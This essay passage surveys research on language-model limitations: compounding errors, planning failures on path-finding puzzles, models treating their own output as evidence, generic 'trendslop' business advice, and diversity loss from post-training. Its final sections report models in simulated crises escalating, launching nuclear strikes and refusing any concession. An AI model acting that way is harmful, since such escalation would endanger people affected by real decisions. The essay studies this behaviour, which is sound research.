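The formula holds only if errors are independent. LeCun acknowledges this. His seminar slides, as described in PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*, include the words "assuming independence of errors". Sawtell-Rickson (2025), in *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?*, notes that LeCun called the assumption a strong one in a 2024 interview.

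The chance of a flawless long answer depends heavily on how a model's errors are distributed. If every token has an independent 0.1% chance of being wrong, an answer of 1,000 tokens is flawless 36.8% of the time. Suppose instead that the model makes no errors on 99% of questions, and gets each token wrong with a probability of 10% on the remaining 1%, which are too hard for it. Its average error rate is still 0.1% per token, but it writes a flawless answer of 1,000 tokens 99% of the time.

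The formula also treats every error as permanent. Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, accepts the algebra but asks whether errors are independent and unrecoverable in systems that check their work. Suppose that an answer goes off course with a probability of 0.001 at each token and, once off course, returns with a probability of 0.01 at each token. As the answer gets longer, the probability that it is on course levels off at 0.01/(0.001 + 0.01), or about 91%. The answer then only needs to be on course when it reaches its conclusion, so an earlier error that the model corrected does no harm.

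An outside check helps even more. If a program can recognise a correct answer, ten independent attempts that each succeed 36.8% of the time will produce at least one correct answer about 99% of the time. At one unrecoverable error per million lines, LeCun's formula would give the 17-million-line Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis about a 4 in 100 million chance of being correct. But Lean rejects faulty steps, and the model or its user can then replace them.

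In another version of the argument, each mistake takes a model further from the kind of text it was trained on. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Contra LeCun on autoregressive LLMs are doomed* replies that unfamiliar text need not be false or incoherent. Counting tokens is also a poor way to measure the reliability of advice, because most of the words in a consultant's report could change without affecting the recommendation.

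It makes more sense to count the judgements on which a recommendation depends. If there are ten, each has a 95% chance of being right, and one mistake ruins the result, the recommendation is sound about 60% of the time. This is a serious problem for strategic advice, since no program will reject a wrong guess about customers the way Lean rejects a faulty step in a proof. But a human consultant relying on the same ten judgements would face the same odds. The difficulty comes from long chains of uncertain reasoning and would remain even if a model produced its whole report at once.

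### The path-finding puzzle

Compounding errors occur while a model is writing. Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024) argue in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* that critics who focus on these errors assume training has produced an accurate predictor. Bachmann and Nagarajan designed a puzzle on which training fails to produce one.

The puzzle is a map in which several separate paths lead away from a starting point. The prompt lists the connections in random order and gives the start and the goal, and the model must write out the path between them. For example, if the connections are 20→14, 5→12, 9→20, 8→3, 5→9 and 12→8, the start is 5 and the goal is 14, then the answer is 5, 9, 20, 14. Working backwards makes the answer easy to find, because only one connection leads into 14, only one leads into 20, and so on back to 5.

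Training on such answers uses teacher forcing, as pretraining does. At each position the model receives the correct text so far, even if it would have written something else. To predict 20, it receives 5 and 9, so it only needs to look up the connection that starts at 9. To predict 14, it looks up the connection that starts at 20. Only the 9 requires planning, because two connections start at 5. Bachmann and Nagarajan call the lookup a "Clever Hans cheat", after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its trainer's involuntary cues.

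Once a model has learned the lookup, predicting the later numbers in the answer no longer trains it to do the backward search. It has to learn the whole search from the first choice alone. If the search has five steps and the model has ten candidate operations for each, there are 100,000 combinations, and only the correct one improves its predictions. Bachmann and Nagarajan checked this by training a model to predict only the first choice, and its predictions were still no better than guesses.

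They trained three kinds of model on 200,000 puzzles of a fixed shape and tested them on new puzzles of the same shape. These are the accuracies for GPT-2 Large, a pretrained OpenAI model from 2019:

| Arms | Nodes per path | Random choice of arm | Ordinary training | Answer hidden in training | Answer reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 50% | 48.9% | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| 5 | 5 | 20% | 19.4% | 99.0% | 99.6% |
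| 10 | 5 | 10% | 10.3% | 97.8% | 99.8% |
| 2 | 20 | 50% | 49.2% | 0% | 99.9% |
| 20 | 5 | 5% | 3.5% | 0% | 99.9% |

With ordinary training, the model did no better than picking an arm at random, and neither did a small Transformer or Mamba, a model with a different design. The models had not learned to plan a path, though they could usually follow one once they were given its first node. When the researchers supplied a randomly chosen first node, the models followed its arm to the end at least 96% of the time, except on the puzzles with 20 arms. When they supplied the correct first node, the small Transformer's accuracy hardly fell even on paths of 40 nodes.

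Replacing the correct text so far with dummy tokens during training makes the lookup impossible, so the model must predict several tokens from the prompt alone. This fix worked for GPT-2 Large on the shorter puzzles with up to ten arms, but the smaller models mostly couldn't learn from it. The other fix was to have the model write the path backwards from the goal.

Reversing the answer changes the order of the training text but not the next-token loss function. Ordinary next-token training can therefore teach the search if the text presents its steps in a helpful order, much as Malach's theorem requires. Failing to plan also raises the loss. On new puzzles with two arms, a model that guesses evenly has a loss of 0.69 at the first choice, while one that can plan has a loss of zero. The ideal predictor would solve every puzzle, but training on answers in their original order fails to find it.

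Bachmann and Nagarajan suspect that the same thing happens with stories. A novelist may decide early that a traitor will turn out to be a double agent, and write the betrayal with that in mind. A model given the betrayal and the confession can predict the resolution without learning that the author planned it first.

Business reports that open with their recommendation have a similar structure. A model trained on them could learn to justify a recommendation it has already been given without learning how to reach one. Letting the model reason before it recommends would correspond to reversing the path. This is conjecture, as is the claim about novels. Bachmann and Nagarajan acknowledge that they have no formal proof, did not test very large models, and do not know whether the failure extends to ordinary text.

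### How general is the path-finding failure?

*Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration* (Frydenlund, 2025) showed that small changes to the puzzle let standard models learn it with ordinary teacher forcing. One change was to let the target during training be any node on the arm, instead of always the last. Some targets are then one step from the start and others are two or three, so the model can learn the backward search in stages. Training on puzzles of different sizes and masking some of the answer also helped. These remedies leave the lookup available at least some of the time, so its presence alone does not explain the failure.

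All of Frydenlund's methods struggled as the puzzles grew, and the largest had only five arms or 15 nodes per path. Frydenlund generated new puzzles throughout training, but with a fixed set of examples and the other original settings, varying the target worked in only 3 of 20 runs. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) also describes the fixed set as harder, and attributes some of the disagreement between studies to its use.

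Accuracy also depends on whether the model has memorised the map or has to read it from the prompt. In *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why*, Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues (2025) had models memorise the individual connections of one very large map, so the prompt no longer needed to list them. They then trained the models on the first step of 75% of the arms and tested them on the rest. With ordinary next-token training, accuracy reached as much as 100% on maps of up to 50,000 nodes. The models had given nodes on the same arm similar internal representations, so they could choose the first step by comparing each option with the goal instead of doing a long search.

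This is a reversal, since Nagarajan helped design the original puzzle to make such training fail. The evidence so far comes only from artificial maps, but if the result carried over to advice, a model might reason more easily about an industry it had read about in training than about confidential figures in the prompt.

*Roll the dice & look before you leap* (Nagarajan, Wu and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up, examined originality rather than correctness, which is closer to the complaint about generic advice. One task was modelled on wordplay such as "What kind of shoes do spies wear? Sneakers." Someone writing this joke has to think of "sneakers" before choosing "shoes" and "spies". In the abstract version, models learned to write two "children" followed by the "parent" that connects them, and then had to produce new valid combinations.

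A model that plans the parent before writing the children only needs to learn which children belong to each parent. With 100 parents and 20 children each, that is 2,000 connections. If it writes the children first, without a plan, it must learn which children go together, or about 40,000 pairs. Training a 2-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma to predict several tokens at once raised the share of valid, new and distinct outputs nearly fivefold on this task and a related one. The next-token models' failures were mostly repeats of their training examples.

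Nagarajan and colleagues describe this as inefficient use of data and expect the gap to narrow as the training set grows. In a trial on news summaries, training models to predict several tokens at once made the larger models' text slightly more varied, but not the smaller models'. The researchers draw no conclusion about reinforcement learning. The experiments therefore support the claim that next-token training is slow to learn some things, but they don't show whether a model trained on trillions of tokens still has too little data on business strategy.

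*How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) repeated the path-finding test with more data. On puzzles with two arms, next-token models stayed at 50% accuracy however many examples they received. Models that also predicted one further token reached 100% with half a million examples. Both kinds wrote one token at a time during testing, so how they generated text cannot explain the difference.

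Huang and colleagues also built a map that branches at every node, where the lookup no longer works. On this map, next-token models improved with more data and parameters, although multi-token training usually did better. Its advantage varied widely on other problems. On a logic problem that requires finding values to satisfy a set of conditions, accuracy rose from 10% to 87% when models predicted seven tokens. On an arithmetic game, it rose only from 60% to 65%.

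Other changes to the training objective also solve the original puzzle, including the masked prediction in *The Factorization Curse* (2024) and the diffusion models in *On the Trainability of Masked Diffusion Language Models via Blockwise Locality* (2026). However, in *Predicting the Order of Upcoming Tokens Improves Language Modeling* (2025), multi-token training failed when the puzzle had five arms of five nodes, while a model that learned to predict the order of upcoming tokens succeeded.

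### Self-generated evidence

The path-finding models fell short of the ideal predictor. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) identified a problem that affects the ideal predictor too. It arises when a model learns from people who knew something it doesn't, and then continues from its own output as though one of those people had written it.

Their simplest example has two boxes, one with a prize and the other with a frog. The model learns from records of an expert who knows where the prize is and always opens the right box. In those records, opening box 1 is perfect evidence that the prize is in box 1. When the model has to choose for itself, it has no information about where the prize is, so it picks a box at random. It then predicts with certainty that it will find the prize, because the expert always found the prize in the chosen box.

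The appliance maker could run into a milder form of this. Suppose a model learns from reports by consultants who had read a confidential customer survey. In half of the markets customers care mainly about quality, and in the other half mainly about price. The consultants recommended a premium product in 90% of the quality markets and 10% of the price markets. The owner gives the model no survey, so it writes "premium" or "low cost" with equal probability. Say it happens to write "premium". Bayes' rule then gives

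P(quality market | "premium") = (0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 90%

The calculation is correct for a report by a consultant who had read the survey. For the model's own report it is wrong, because the model chose "premium" without any information about the market. Suppose the model then recommends "premium" again in a second section, and that the consultants' sections were independent of each other once they knew the survey. After that, the owner mentions a fact about customers that is four times as likely in a price market as in a quality market. The model's probability that this is a quality market develops as follows:

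| | Own text counted as evidence | Own text not counted |
|---|---|---|
| Before writing | 50% | 50% |
| After one "premium" recommendation | 90% | 50% |
| After two | 98.8% | 50% |
| After the owner's contrary fact | 95.3% | 20% |

The model in the middle column has an 86% probability of recommending the premium product in its next section, compared with 26% if it ignored its own earlier text. The two arbitrary recommendations in that text outweigh the owner's good evidence.

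Ortega and colleagues simulated a longer version with five slot machines. The best machine paid out 75% of the time and each of the others 25%. The expert, who knew which was best, chose it 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. A model that counted its own choices as evidence settled on a wrong machine in two of three runs. In one of those runs, it chose machine 3 on 19 of 20 turns and won five times.

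The model kept choosing a machine despite losses because it counted its own choices as evidence that the machine was the best one. With their numbers, each choice multiplies the odds that the chosen machine is the best, compared with any other, by 0.6/0.1, or 6. A loss multiplies them by 0.25/0.75, or one third, so a losing turn still doubles the odds in favour of that machine. When the model did not count its choices as evidence, a loss reduced the odds to a third of their previous value, and all three runs ended mostly on the best machine.

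The remedy is to treat the model's own output as an intervention, which the mathematics of causation writes as do(a). If θ is the hidden fact, a the model's action and o what it observes afterwards, the two ways of updating are

P(θ | a, o) ∝ P(θ) · P(a | θ) · P(o | θ, a)

P(θ | do(a), o) ∝ P(θ) · P(o | θ, a)

The second formula leaves out P(a | θ), the evidence the action would have provided if an informed expert had taken it. The model still learns from the consequences of its action.

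Ortega and colleagues propose counterfactual teaching as a way to train a model to update like this. The model acts, an expert who knows the hidden fact reveals what they would have done, and training makes the expert's choice more probable. The model then continues from its own choice. This method keeps the usual logarithmic loss but needs an expert who can respond to whatever the model does. Existing documents can't replace that expert, because they don't record what a consultant would have written after the model's paragraph. Learning the correction from recorded demonstrations alone was an open problem in 2021.

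This result supports the pretraining explanation better than the other formal results do, because neither greater capability nor more text of the same kind would remove the error. But the error arises only when a relevant fact is hidden from the model. If the owner pastes the survey into the prompt, the consultants' choices add no information about the market, and the two formulas agree. They also agree for the intermediate steps in Malach's theorem, because those steps follow from the input alone. Ortega and colleagues expect the effect to be small whenever the context is informative enough.

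Post-training could also reduce this error. Chat systems mark which words came from the user and which from the model, so a model could learn to give them different weight. When raters or experts who know the facts a model lacks correct its own answers, the result is close to counterfactual teaching. How often deployed models make this error in strategic conversations has to be measured, because it does not follow from the derivation.

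### From proofs to strategic advice

The proofs about planning are narrow. Huang and colleagues proved that multi-token training leads a simplified two-layer Transformer to search backwards on maps with two arms and three nodes per path. Bachmann and Nagarajan's estimate of an exponentially long search assumes that a partly correct search gets no credit, and Noroozizadeh and colleagues found a setting in which models learned the first step anyway. Ortega and colleagues showed that an ideal imitator draws false conclusions from its own actions when it lacks information that the people it imitates had.

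None of this is a theorem about strategic advice. Such a theorem would have to define good advice for a given firm, specify what the prompt leaves out, and cover all the training a model receives after pretraining. Apart from a separate result on factual errors, the formal work does not show that any of the five failures is unavoidable. The strongest version of the pretraining explanation is therefore unproven, and the case for the more moderate version depends on how models behave when people ask them for advice.

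## Why do models recommend the same fashionable strategies?

Most of the evidence that models give generic business advice comes from the study that Rogelberg reported, *Researchers Asked LLMs for Strategic Advice. They Got "Trendslop" in Return* (Romasanta, Thomas and Levina, 2026, *Harvard Business Review*). The study had seven leading models choose between opposite ways of running a company. One choice, which the appliance maker also faced, was between differentiation (a distinctive, usually premium product) and commoditisation (competing on low cost). The others were augmenting workers with technology or automating their jobs, the long term or the short term, collaboration or competition, exploring new business or exploiting the existing one, radical or incremental change, and centralised or decentralised control.

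Each model made each choice 50 times, for a total of 2,450 answers. The models consistently favoured the same side of most choices, especially differentiation, augmentation and the long term. They clearly disagreed only about exploration and exploitation. ChatGPT tended to favour exploring, while other models leaned towards exploiting what a firm already does well, according to *AI Strategy Consulting*, the University of Duisburg-Essen's summary of the study.

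Romasanta and colleagues then tried to shift these preferences. In more than 15,000 trials, they varied the prompt, for example by asking for the pros and cons. No prompt moved the choices on differentiation or augmentation by as much as 2%, but choices on the other five tensions moved by about 22%. Swapping the order of the two options shifted the choices by 19%. They also varied the description of the company in more than 15,000 trials on ChatGPT alone, and this added context shifted the choices by 11%.

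The order of the options had a larger effect on the models' answers than a description of the company did, even though the order contains no information about the company. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because only ChatGPT received the descriptions. The order effect is still the most damaging result in the study, because an answer that depends on the order of the options is unreliable whichever strategy is right.

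When the prompt did not require a choice, models often recommended both options. Strategy researchers generally consider this risky because it leaves a firm without clear priorities. The appliance maker can spend its money on better motors or on a cheaper assembly line, and advice to do both doesn't help the owner decide between them.

### The explanation from the training text

Romasanta and colleagues attribute models' preference for fashionable strategies to their training data. In current business writing, "differentiation", "augmentation" and "collaboration" have pleasant associations, while "commoditisation" has unpleasant ones. A model trained to predict text will therefore predict the answer that is socially desirable on the Internet. This explanation is close to McBride's frequency argument, but it puts more weight on the connotations of particular words.

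Those connotations may have little to do with strategy. Few executives would say they want to commoditise their product. Michael Porter, the strategy theorist most associated with this choice, called the low-cost option "cost leadership". If the models' preference weakened when prompts said "cost leadership" instead of "commoditisation", the study's result was partly due to the negative connotations of the word.

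The training text probably explains why the models favour differentiation, but it doesn't so easily explain why they favour it so consistently. If 80% of the relevant writing recommended differentiation, a model that had learned this perfectly would, at temperature 1, choose it about 40 times in 50. It would have only about a 1 in 5,000 chance of choosing it at least 49 times. Near-unanimous answers would require near-unanimous writing, or sampler settings or later training that exaggerated the majority view. Textbooks have taught cost leadership for decades, which counts against the first explanation. The study can't show which explanation is right, because developers had already post-trained all seven models.

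### What raters reward

A rival explanation is that models learn to recommend fashionable strategies from the people who rate answers during preference training. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Verbalized Sampling* that raters prefer typical text even when it is no more correct than the alternative, a tendency they call typicality bias. This fits older findings in psychology that people like what is familiar and tend to believe statements that are easy to read.

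They tested the idea on HelpSteer, a public dataset in which answers have separate ratings for correctness and for overall helpfulness. It contained 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings. They then modelled the helpfulness rating as

r(x, y) = u(x, y) + α · log π₀(y | x)

plus a noise term. Here u is the real usefulness of answer y to prompt x, π₀(y | x) is the probability that a base model gives the answer, and α measures typicality bias. With no bias, α would be zero. The estimate was 0.57 using the base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 and 0.65 using that of GLM 4.5, a Chinese model. Base models also give clear, grammatical text a high probability, so some of this may be a reasonable taste for good writing.

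Putting this reward into the earlier solution for preference training gives

π(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x)^(1 + α/β) · exp(u(x, y)/β)

Any positive α makes the exponent greater than 1, which has the same effect as lowering the temperature. Take the earlier model that recommends the premium product 70% of the time, and let raters consider both recommendations equally useful. With α at 0.57 and β at 0.1, the exponent is 6.7 and the premium share rises to 99.7%. Without typicality bias it would stay at 70%. (These figures only illustrate the mechanism, since the estimate of α used average log-probabilities per token, which do not carry over directly to whole answers.)

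Raters could counteract the typicality bias if they knew that low cost was the better strategy. In this example, they would have to score it 0.57 points higher on usefulness for the model to recommend the two strategies equally often, compared with 0.08 points without the bias. Raters rarely know which option is better in a high-stakes judgement, so the model is likely to recommend the familiar one.

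On this account, models learn the favoured strategy in pretraining and raters exaggerate the preference for it. But raters may also reward answers that sound pleasant. Advice to augment workers is nicer to read than advice to replace them, so a rater might prefer it even if business writing were evenly divided between the two. In that case, preference training would create the bias. Zhang and colleagues measured a preference for typical text, so their result doesn't show how strong the preference for pleasant text is.

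The training method can exaggerate a majority preference even without typicality bias. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* attributes the loss of variety to the penalty for moving away from the starting model, which causes training to give majority opinions too much weight. Suppose the starting model recommends the premium product half the time, and 60% of raters prefer that recommendation. In the standard model of preferences, the premium answer's reward is then higher by log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. If the penalty's weight, β, is 1, the trained model recommends the premium product 60% of the time, matching the raters. If β is 0.1, it does so 98% of the time. The paper proposes splitting the penalty into a term that rewards variety and a term that rewards closeness to the starting model, so that developers can set them separately.

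### How much variety do models lose?

Researchers have studied repetitive slogans, jokes and stories much more than repetitive strategies. For *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), Jiang, Chai and colleagues had 25 models answer 100 open-ended requests from real chatbot conversations, 50 times each at temperature 1. They converted each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning and measured how similar the lists were, with 1 as the maximum. When one model answered the same request repeatedly, the average similarity was above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Between different models, the average ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two of Alibaba's Qwen models, asked for a motto for a page about success and wealth, both wrote "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself."

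These numbers make the effect look larger than it is. Jiang and colleagues compared them with the similarity of answers to unrelated requests, which is only about 0.11, but two answers to the same request share a subject and a format. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) found in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that such answers typically have a similarity of 0.70 to 0.72 even when they express different ideas, and that 20 to 32% of those pairs exceed 0.8. The pairs in the original study exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so part of the effect remains.

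The critique also applies to the strategy study. When Schaeffer and colleagues had 15 models write 750 metaphors about time, 80.5% of the responses used a river. People have compared time to a river since Heraclitus, so the models may have lost variety or may just be reflecting what people write. Only a matched set of human answers could show which. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect some online, but suspected that language models had written most of them. Likewise, if 19 out of 20 consultants would tell the appliance maker to go premium, the models' answers are conventional, but no more so than the human advice they might replace.

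A model's answers can also be compared with those of its base model. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) tested the 7-billion-parameter versions of Olmo 3, which the developers released after each stage of training. Each version wrote 16 answers to every prompt at temperature 0.6, on 15 tasks that included summaries, mathematics, fiction and contested moral questions. The table shows how the variety of meaning in the answers changed, as a percentage of the base model's variety.

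| Version | Instruction tuning | Preference training | Outcome training | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think, which reasons before answering | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct, which answers directly | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero, with no instruction or preference training | none | none | −7 | 93% |

Both of the ordinary versions lost the most variety before preference training. This counts against an explanation based only on raters, and also against one based on the next-token loss, since instruction tuning uses the same loss as pretraining. Karouzos and colleagues suggest that the training examples were responsible. Two other models wrote all the reasoning examples for Think. Instruct started from Think's instruction-tuned model but then trained on examples from more sources, and it typically regained 40% of the lost variety before preference training removed much of what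 was left. Some of the preference data for Instruct came from a GPT model's judgements, so any human taste for typical text reached Instruct partly through that model.

Losing some of this variety was an improvement, because a base model that gets a sum wrong in ten different ways also counts as varied. When only correct answers were counted, 83% of the drop in variety remained on a test of following precise instructions, but only 38% on a set of programming problems. In fiction, the post-trained models' stories had become formulaic, but a language model acting as judge still preferred them to the base model's in more than 97% of comparisons.

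Instruction tuning doesn't always narrow a model's answers. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) found that answers can be too varied or too uniform, depending on the model and the data, and that training on examples can correct both errors. The evidence more consistently suggests that preference training reduces variety. In a test on the 70-billion-parameter Tulu 3, *Verbalized Sampling* reports a diversity score of 22.5% for the base model and 5.3% after preference training.

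Post-training examples can also introduce fashions. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) describes how Hamilton and Mimno traced a stock story about a lighthouse and a character called Elias to 3,053 stories in one open model's post-training data. A similar search could show how often such data contains advice to differentiate.

### What models know and what they answer

Testing the training-text explanation requires comparing models' answers with the frequencies in web text, and *Verbalized Sampling* did this in a small experiment. When asked to name a US state, with 50 answers collected from each model, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet gave a few states far more often than a corpus of about 900 million web documents would predict. When asked instead to list all possible answers with their probabilities, both models came closer to the web frequencies. The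 Kullback–Leibler divergence from those frequencies fell from 0.54 to 0.14 for GPT-4.1 and from 0.76 to 0.15 for Claude.

Both models had apparently learned roughly how often each state is mentioned on the web, but did not follow those frequencies when they had to give a single answer. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) attributes such gaps to post-training. If the same happens with strategy, a model could describe experts as split 70–30 over the appliance maker's choice and still recommend the premium product in all 50 runs. The runs would then show the model's most likely answer, but not how divided its training text was.

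This suggests that the owner should ask for several strategies with a probability for each. On Tulu 3, such prompts kept the diversity score at about 15% after preference training, roughly two thirds of the base model's level. Schaeffer and colleagues found a more limited benefit from rewording requests for metaphors. Their most effective prompts cut the most common idea's share of the classifiable answers from 48% to about 35%, but did not significantly increase the number of different ideas. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that changing the prompt or sampling cannot solve the problem alone. However, they tested suppressing the model's reasoning, which did not restore variety, rather than asking it for a range of answers.

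The model's probabilities may only describe what people write, so a longer list of strategies is useful only if the owner has another way to choose from it.

### Is a steady preference an error?

When a question forces a choice but says little about the company, it has no correct answer, so models are not necessarily wrong to recommend the same strategy every time. Doing so could even be the best policy, and varying the answer to an identical question would not be a sign of good judgement. If 60% of firms fitting a vague description would do better with a premium product, an adviser who always recommends one is right 60% of the time, while an adviser who recommends it in a random 60% of cases is right only 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²).

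Models also show preferences when neither option is better. Alonso (2026) had 42 models choose between pairs of ordinary words, with no intended correct answer. The 48,316 answers depended measurably on the order of the words, the words themselves and weak hints in the surrounding sentence. Some of the preferences in the strategy study may be no more meaningful than these, and its 19% order effect looks like the same phenomenon.

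The objection weakens once the prompt contains facts that bear on the choice. Suppose the owner of the 60–40 firm adds that customers cannot tell one kettle from another. If this is six times as common among firms that would do better with low cost as among firms that would do better with a premium product, the odds in favour of the premium product fall from 3:2 to 1:4, a probability of 20%. A good adviser would then recommend low cost every time, whereas an 11% shift would leave a strong preference for the premium product almost unchanged.

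How bad the 11% is depends on what the descriptions contained. Whether a company is a start-up or a conglomerate may have little bearing on whether it should differentiate, so a sensible consultant might not change the advice either. The preference for long-term strategies is harder to excuse. According to the University of Duisburg-Essen summary, it appeared even where short-term measures might decide whether the firm survived. A fairer test would use pairs of descriptions that differ only in one fact that strategy experts agree should reverse the recommendation, and count how often the models reverse it.

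*Strategy Trendslop as Parasitic Spontaneous Order* reports a pilot replication with 240 runs, covering two models, four of the tensions and three versions of the prompt, or about ten runs per combination. GPT-4o mostly gave the fashionable answer under generic prompts, but reversed its recommendation when given specific information about the organisation. It also answered directly in 98% of runs with that information, compared with 72% under generic prompts. The reversal conflicts with Romasanta and colleagues' finding that context had only a small effect, though the pilot is tiny and the two studies may have supplied different kinds of information.

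The pilot also included prompts that told the models to argue for the unfashionable side. Claude Sonnet 4.5 failed to do so in 75% of runs, and GPT-4o failed in 27.5%. Claude still favoured collaboration when the prompt explicitly told it to argue for aggressive competition. The paper attributes this to values instilled by reinforcement learning, but the two models come from different companies and also differ in pretraining, so comparing them can't identify the cause.

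Choi's *Exploring Bias and Flexibility in LLM Strategic Decision-Making* tested models on six scenarios from the history of the carmaker Tesla. The models chose technology leadership too often, and their choices changed when the scenario named the company. When they saw the name, the models could have relied on Tesla's reputation for technology, or on information about what Tesla really did and how that turned out. A test of judgement should therefore use companies that don't appear in the models' training data.

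### The same questions put to a base model

Base models would help to separate these explanations, because each predicts that the preference for differentiation appears at a different point in training.

| Source of the preference | Base model | After instruction tuning | After preference training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training text alone | Strong | Strong | Strong |
| Raters' taste for typical answers | Mild | Mild | Strong |
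| Raters' taste for pleasant answers | Absent or reversed | Absent or reversed | Strong |
| Narrow instruction examples | Mild or absent | Strong | Strong |

If a base model already gave differentiation 95%, later training would explain little of the preference. A rise from 70% to 97% would mean that later training reshaped a preference the base model already had, and a rise from 50% would mean that later training created the preference.

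The exploration question could help distinguish two preferences that raters may have, one for typical answers and one for pleasant answers, because models gave different answers to it. A preference for typical answers should push each model further towards the answer its base model favoured. If raters share a preference for pleasant answers, it should push all the models towards the same answer, even those whose base models favoured a different one.

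A base model continues documents, so researchers would have to pose the question as, for example, a board memo that breaks off just before its recommendation. With an open model, they can read the probabilities of both options directly instead of relying on repeated runs, which may all return the favourite. They would also need to swap the order of the options, use "cost leadership" as well as "commoditisation", and try several kinds of document, because a consultant's memo and a textbook chapter may lead to different recommendations. The post-trained model would have to complete the same documents.

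## Why do models escalate in simulated crises?

Much of the concern about language models and war goes back to *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024), which tested models that are now several generations old. In each simulation, one model played all eight fictional nations for 14 turns, each representing a day. On every turn, each nation wrote private reasoning and then chose from 27 actions, ranging from peace talks to a full nuclear attack. GPT-3.5 summarised the consequences, and the summary became part of the next prompt. The team tested five models on three opening situations (a neutral one, an invasion and a cyberattack), with ten runs of each combination.

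Even in the neutral situation, the nations had reasons to fight, because the researchers gave them conflicting histories and goals. One nation, Orange, wanted its historic borders back "by all available means". The researchers also told the models that their actions would have real-world consequences, and did not tell them it was a simulation.

They scored each action by severity: −2 for de-escalation, 0 for waiting or sending a message, 4 for posturing such as a military build-up, 12 for non-violent escalation such as sanctions, 28 for violence and 60 for a nuclear strike. A nation's escalation score for a turn is the sum over its actions. These are the results for the neutral situation, with each kind of action as a share of all actions:

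| Model | Non-violent escalation | Violent escalation | Nuclear strikes | Mean escalation score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Base | 11.60% | 5.65% | 7.08% | 19.10 |
| GPT-3.5 | 11.02% | 2.00% | 0.21% | 20.87 |
| GPT-4 | 4.78% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 9.78 |
| Claude 2.0 | 1.74% | 0.03% | 0.00% | 4.79 |
| Llama 2 Chat | 2.84% | 2.58% | 0.20% | 4.44 |

GPT-4-Base was the only one of the five models that had not gone through preference training. Its closest match is GPT-4, and nuclear strikes made up 7.08% of GPT-4-Base's actions and none of GPT-4's. This suggests that preference training removes nuclear strikes, but GPT-3.5 had a mean escalation score as high as the base model's even though OpenAI had post-trained it too.

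The action counts show that the two similar scores came from different behaviour. GPT-4-Base launched an average of 20.4 nuclear strikes per run. At 60 points each, spread over eight nations and 14 turns, these account for 10.9 of its 19.1 points. GPT-3.5 launched 1.2 per run, which account for only 0.6 of its 20.9 points. Its other escalation adds 9.7 points, so about half of its score must have come from posturing, such as arming and manoeuvring. It also took about twice as many actions as the base model, which matters because the score sums actions. Its score rose from 10.15 on the first turn to 26.02 on the last. Because GPT-3.5 was trained from a different base model, we can't tell from its results whether post-training caused this behaviour or left it in place.

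It is also unclear how much GPT-4-Base was responding to the game. Two of the 27 actions are nuclear, so a program that picked actions at random would choose a nuclear strike 7.4% of the time, almost exactly as often as the base model did. Such a program would choose violent escalation 14.8% of the time, far more often than the base model did, so the model's choices weren't purely random. But the model's private reasoning included the opening text of *Star Wars*, a copy of the instruction to write private reasoning, and "blahblah blahblah blah". Before one full nuclear attack, it wrote "I just want to have peace in the world." These outputs look more like trouble with the format than a considered preference for nuclear war.

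The base model also received less information because it could take only short prompts. The researchers left out the list of past actions and relied on the summaries of consequences. Leaving out the list made no significant difference to GPT-4, GPT-3.5 or Claude 2.0. But those models could follow instructions, so the result is weak evidence about a model that could not. Controlled comparisons of base and post-trained models need tasks that both can do.

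None of the five models significantly de-escalated over the 14 turns, and all built up their forces. People in similar war games tend to be more cautious. Rivera and colleagues did not test why the models escalate, but they guess that the international relations literature is partly responsible, because scholars in the field mostly analyse how nations escalate.

### A tournament between newer models

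The models in a more recent experiment could all reason coherently about strategy. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash lead two fictional nuclear powers modelled loosely on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Across 21 games, each pair of models met six times and each model played itself once. On every turn, both sides assessed the situation, predicted the other's move and announced an intention. They then chose one of 30 actions, from complete surrender to an all-out attack on the enemy's cities, and the action didn't have to match the announcement.

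In 95% of the games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in limited strikes on military targets. The exception was GPT-5.2's game against itself, which ran for 40 turns without going beyond nuclear signalling. In 76% of the games, a model threatened a strategic nuclear attack. No model chose any of the eight available concessions, however badly it was losing.

GPT-5.2 escalated more and won more often when a game had a deadline. Against the other models, it lost all four of its open-ended games but won six of eight games with a deadline. It used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its open-ended games and in every game with a deadline. Claude won all six of its open-ended games against the other models but only two of six with a deadline.

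Payne attributes GPT-5.2's restraint to preference training. If raters reward diplomatic answers and mark down aggressive ones, a model may learn to avoid escalation for its own sake, even when restraint is causing it to lose the game. On this account, training sets a high threshold for escalation, which a model can cross when it faces certain defeat. Payne sees signs of the training even in GPT-5.2's late strikes, which the model described as limited to military targets and avoiding population centres.

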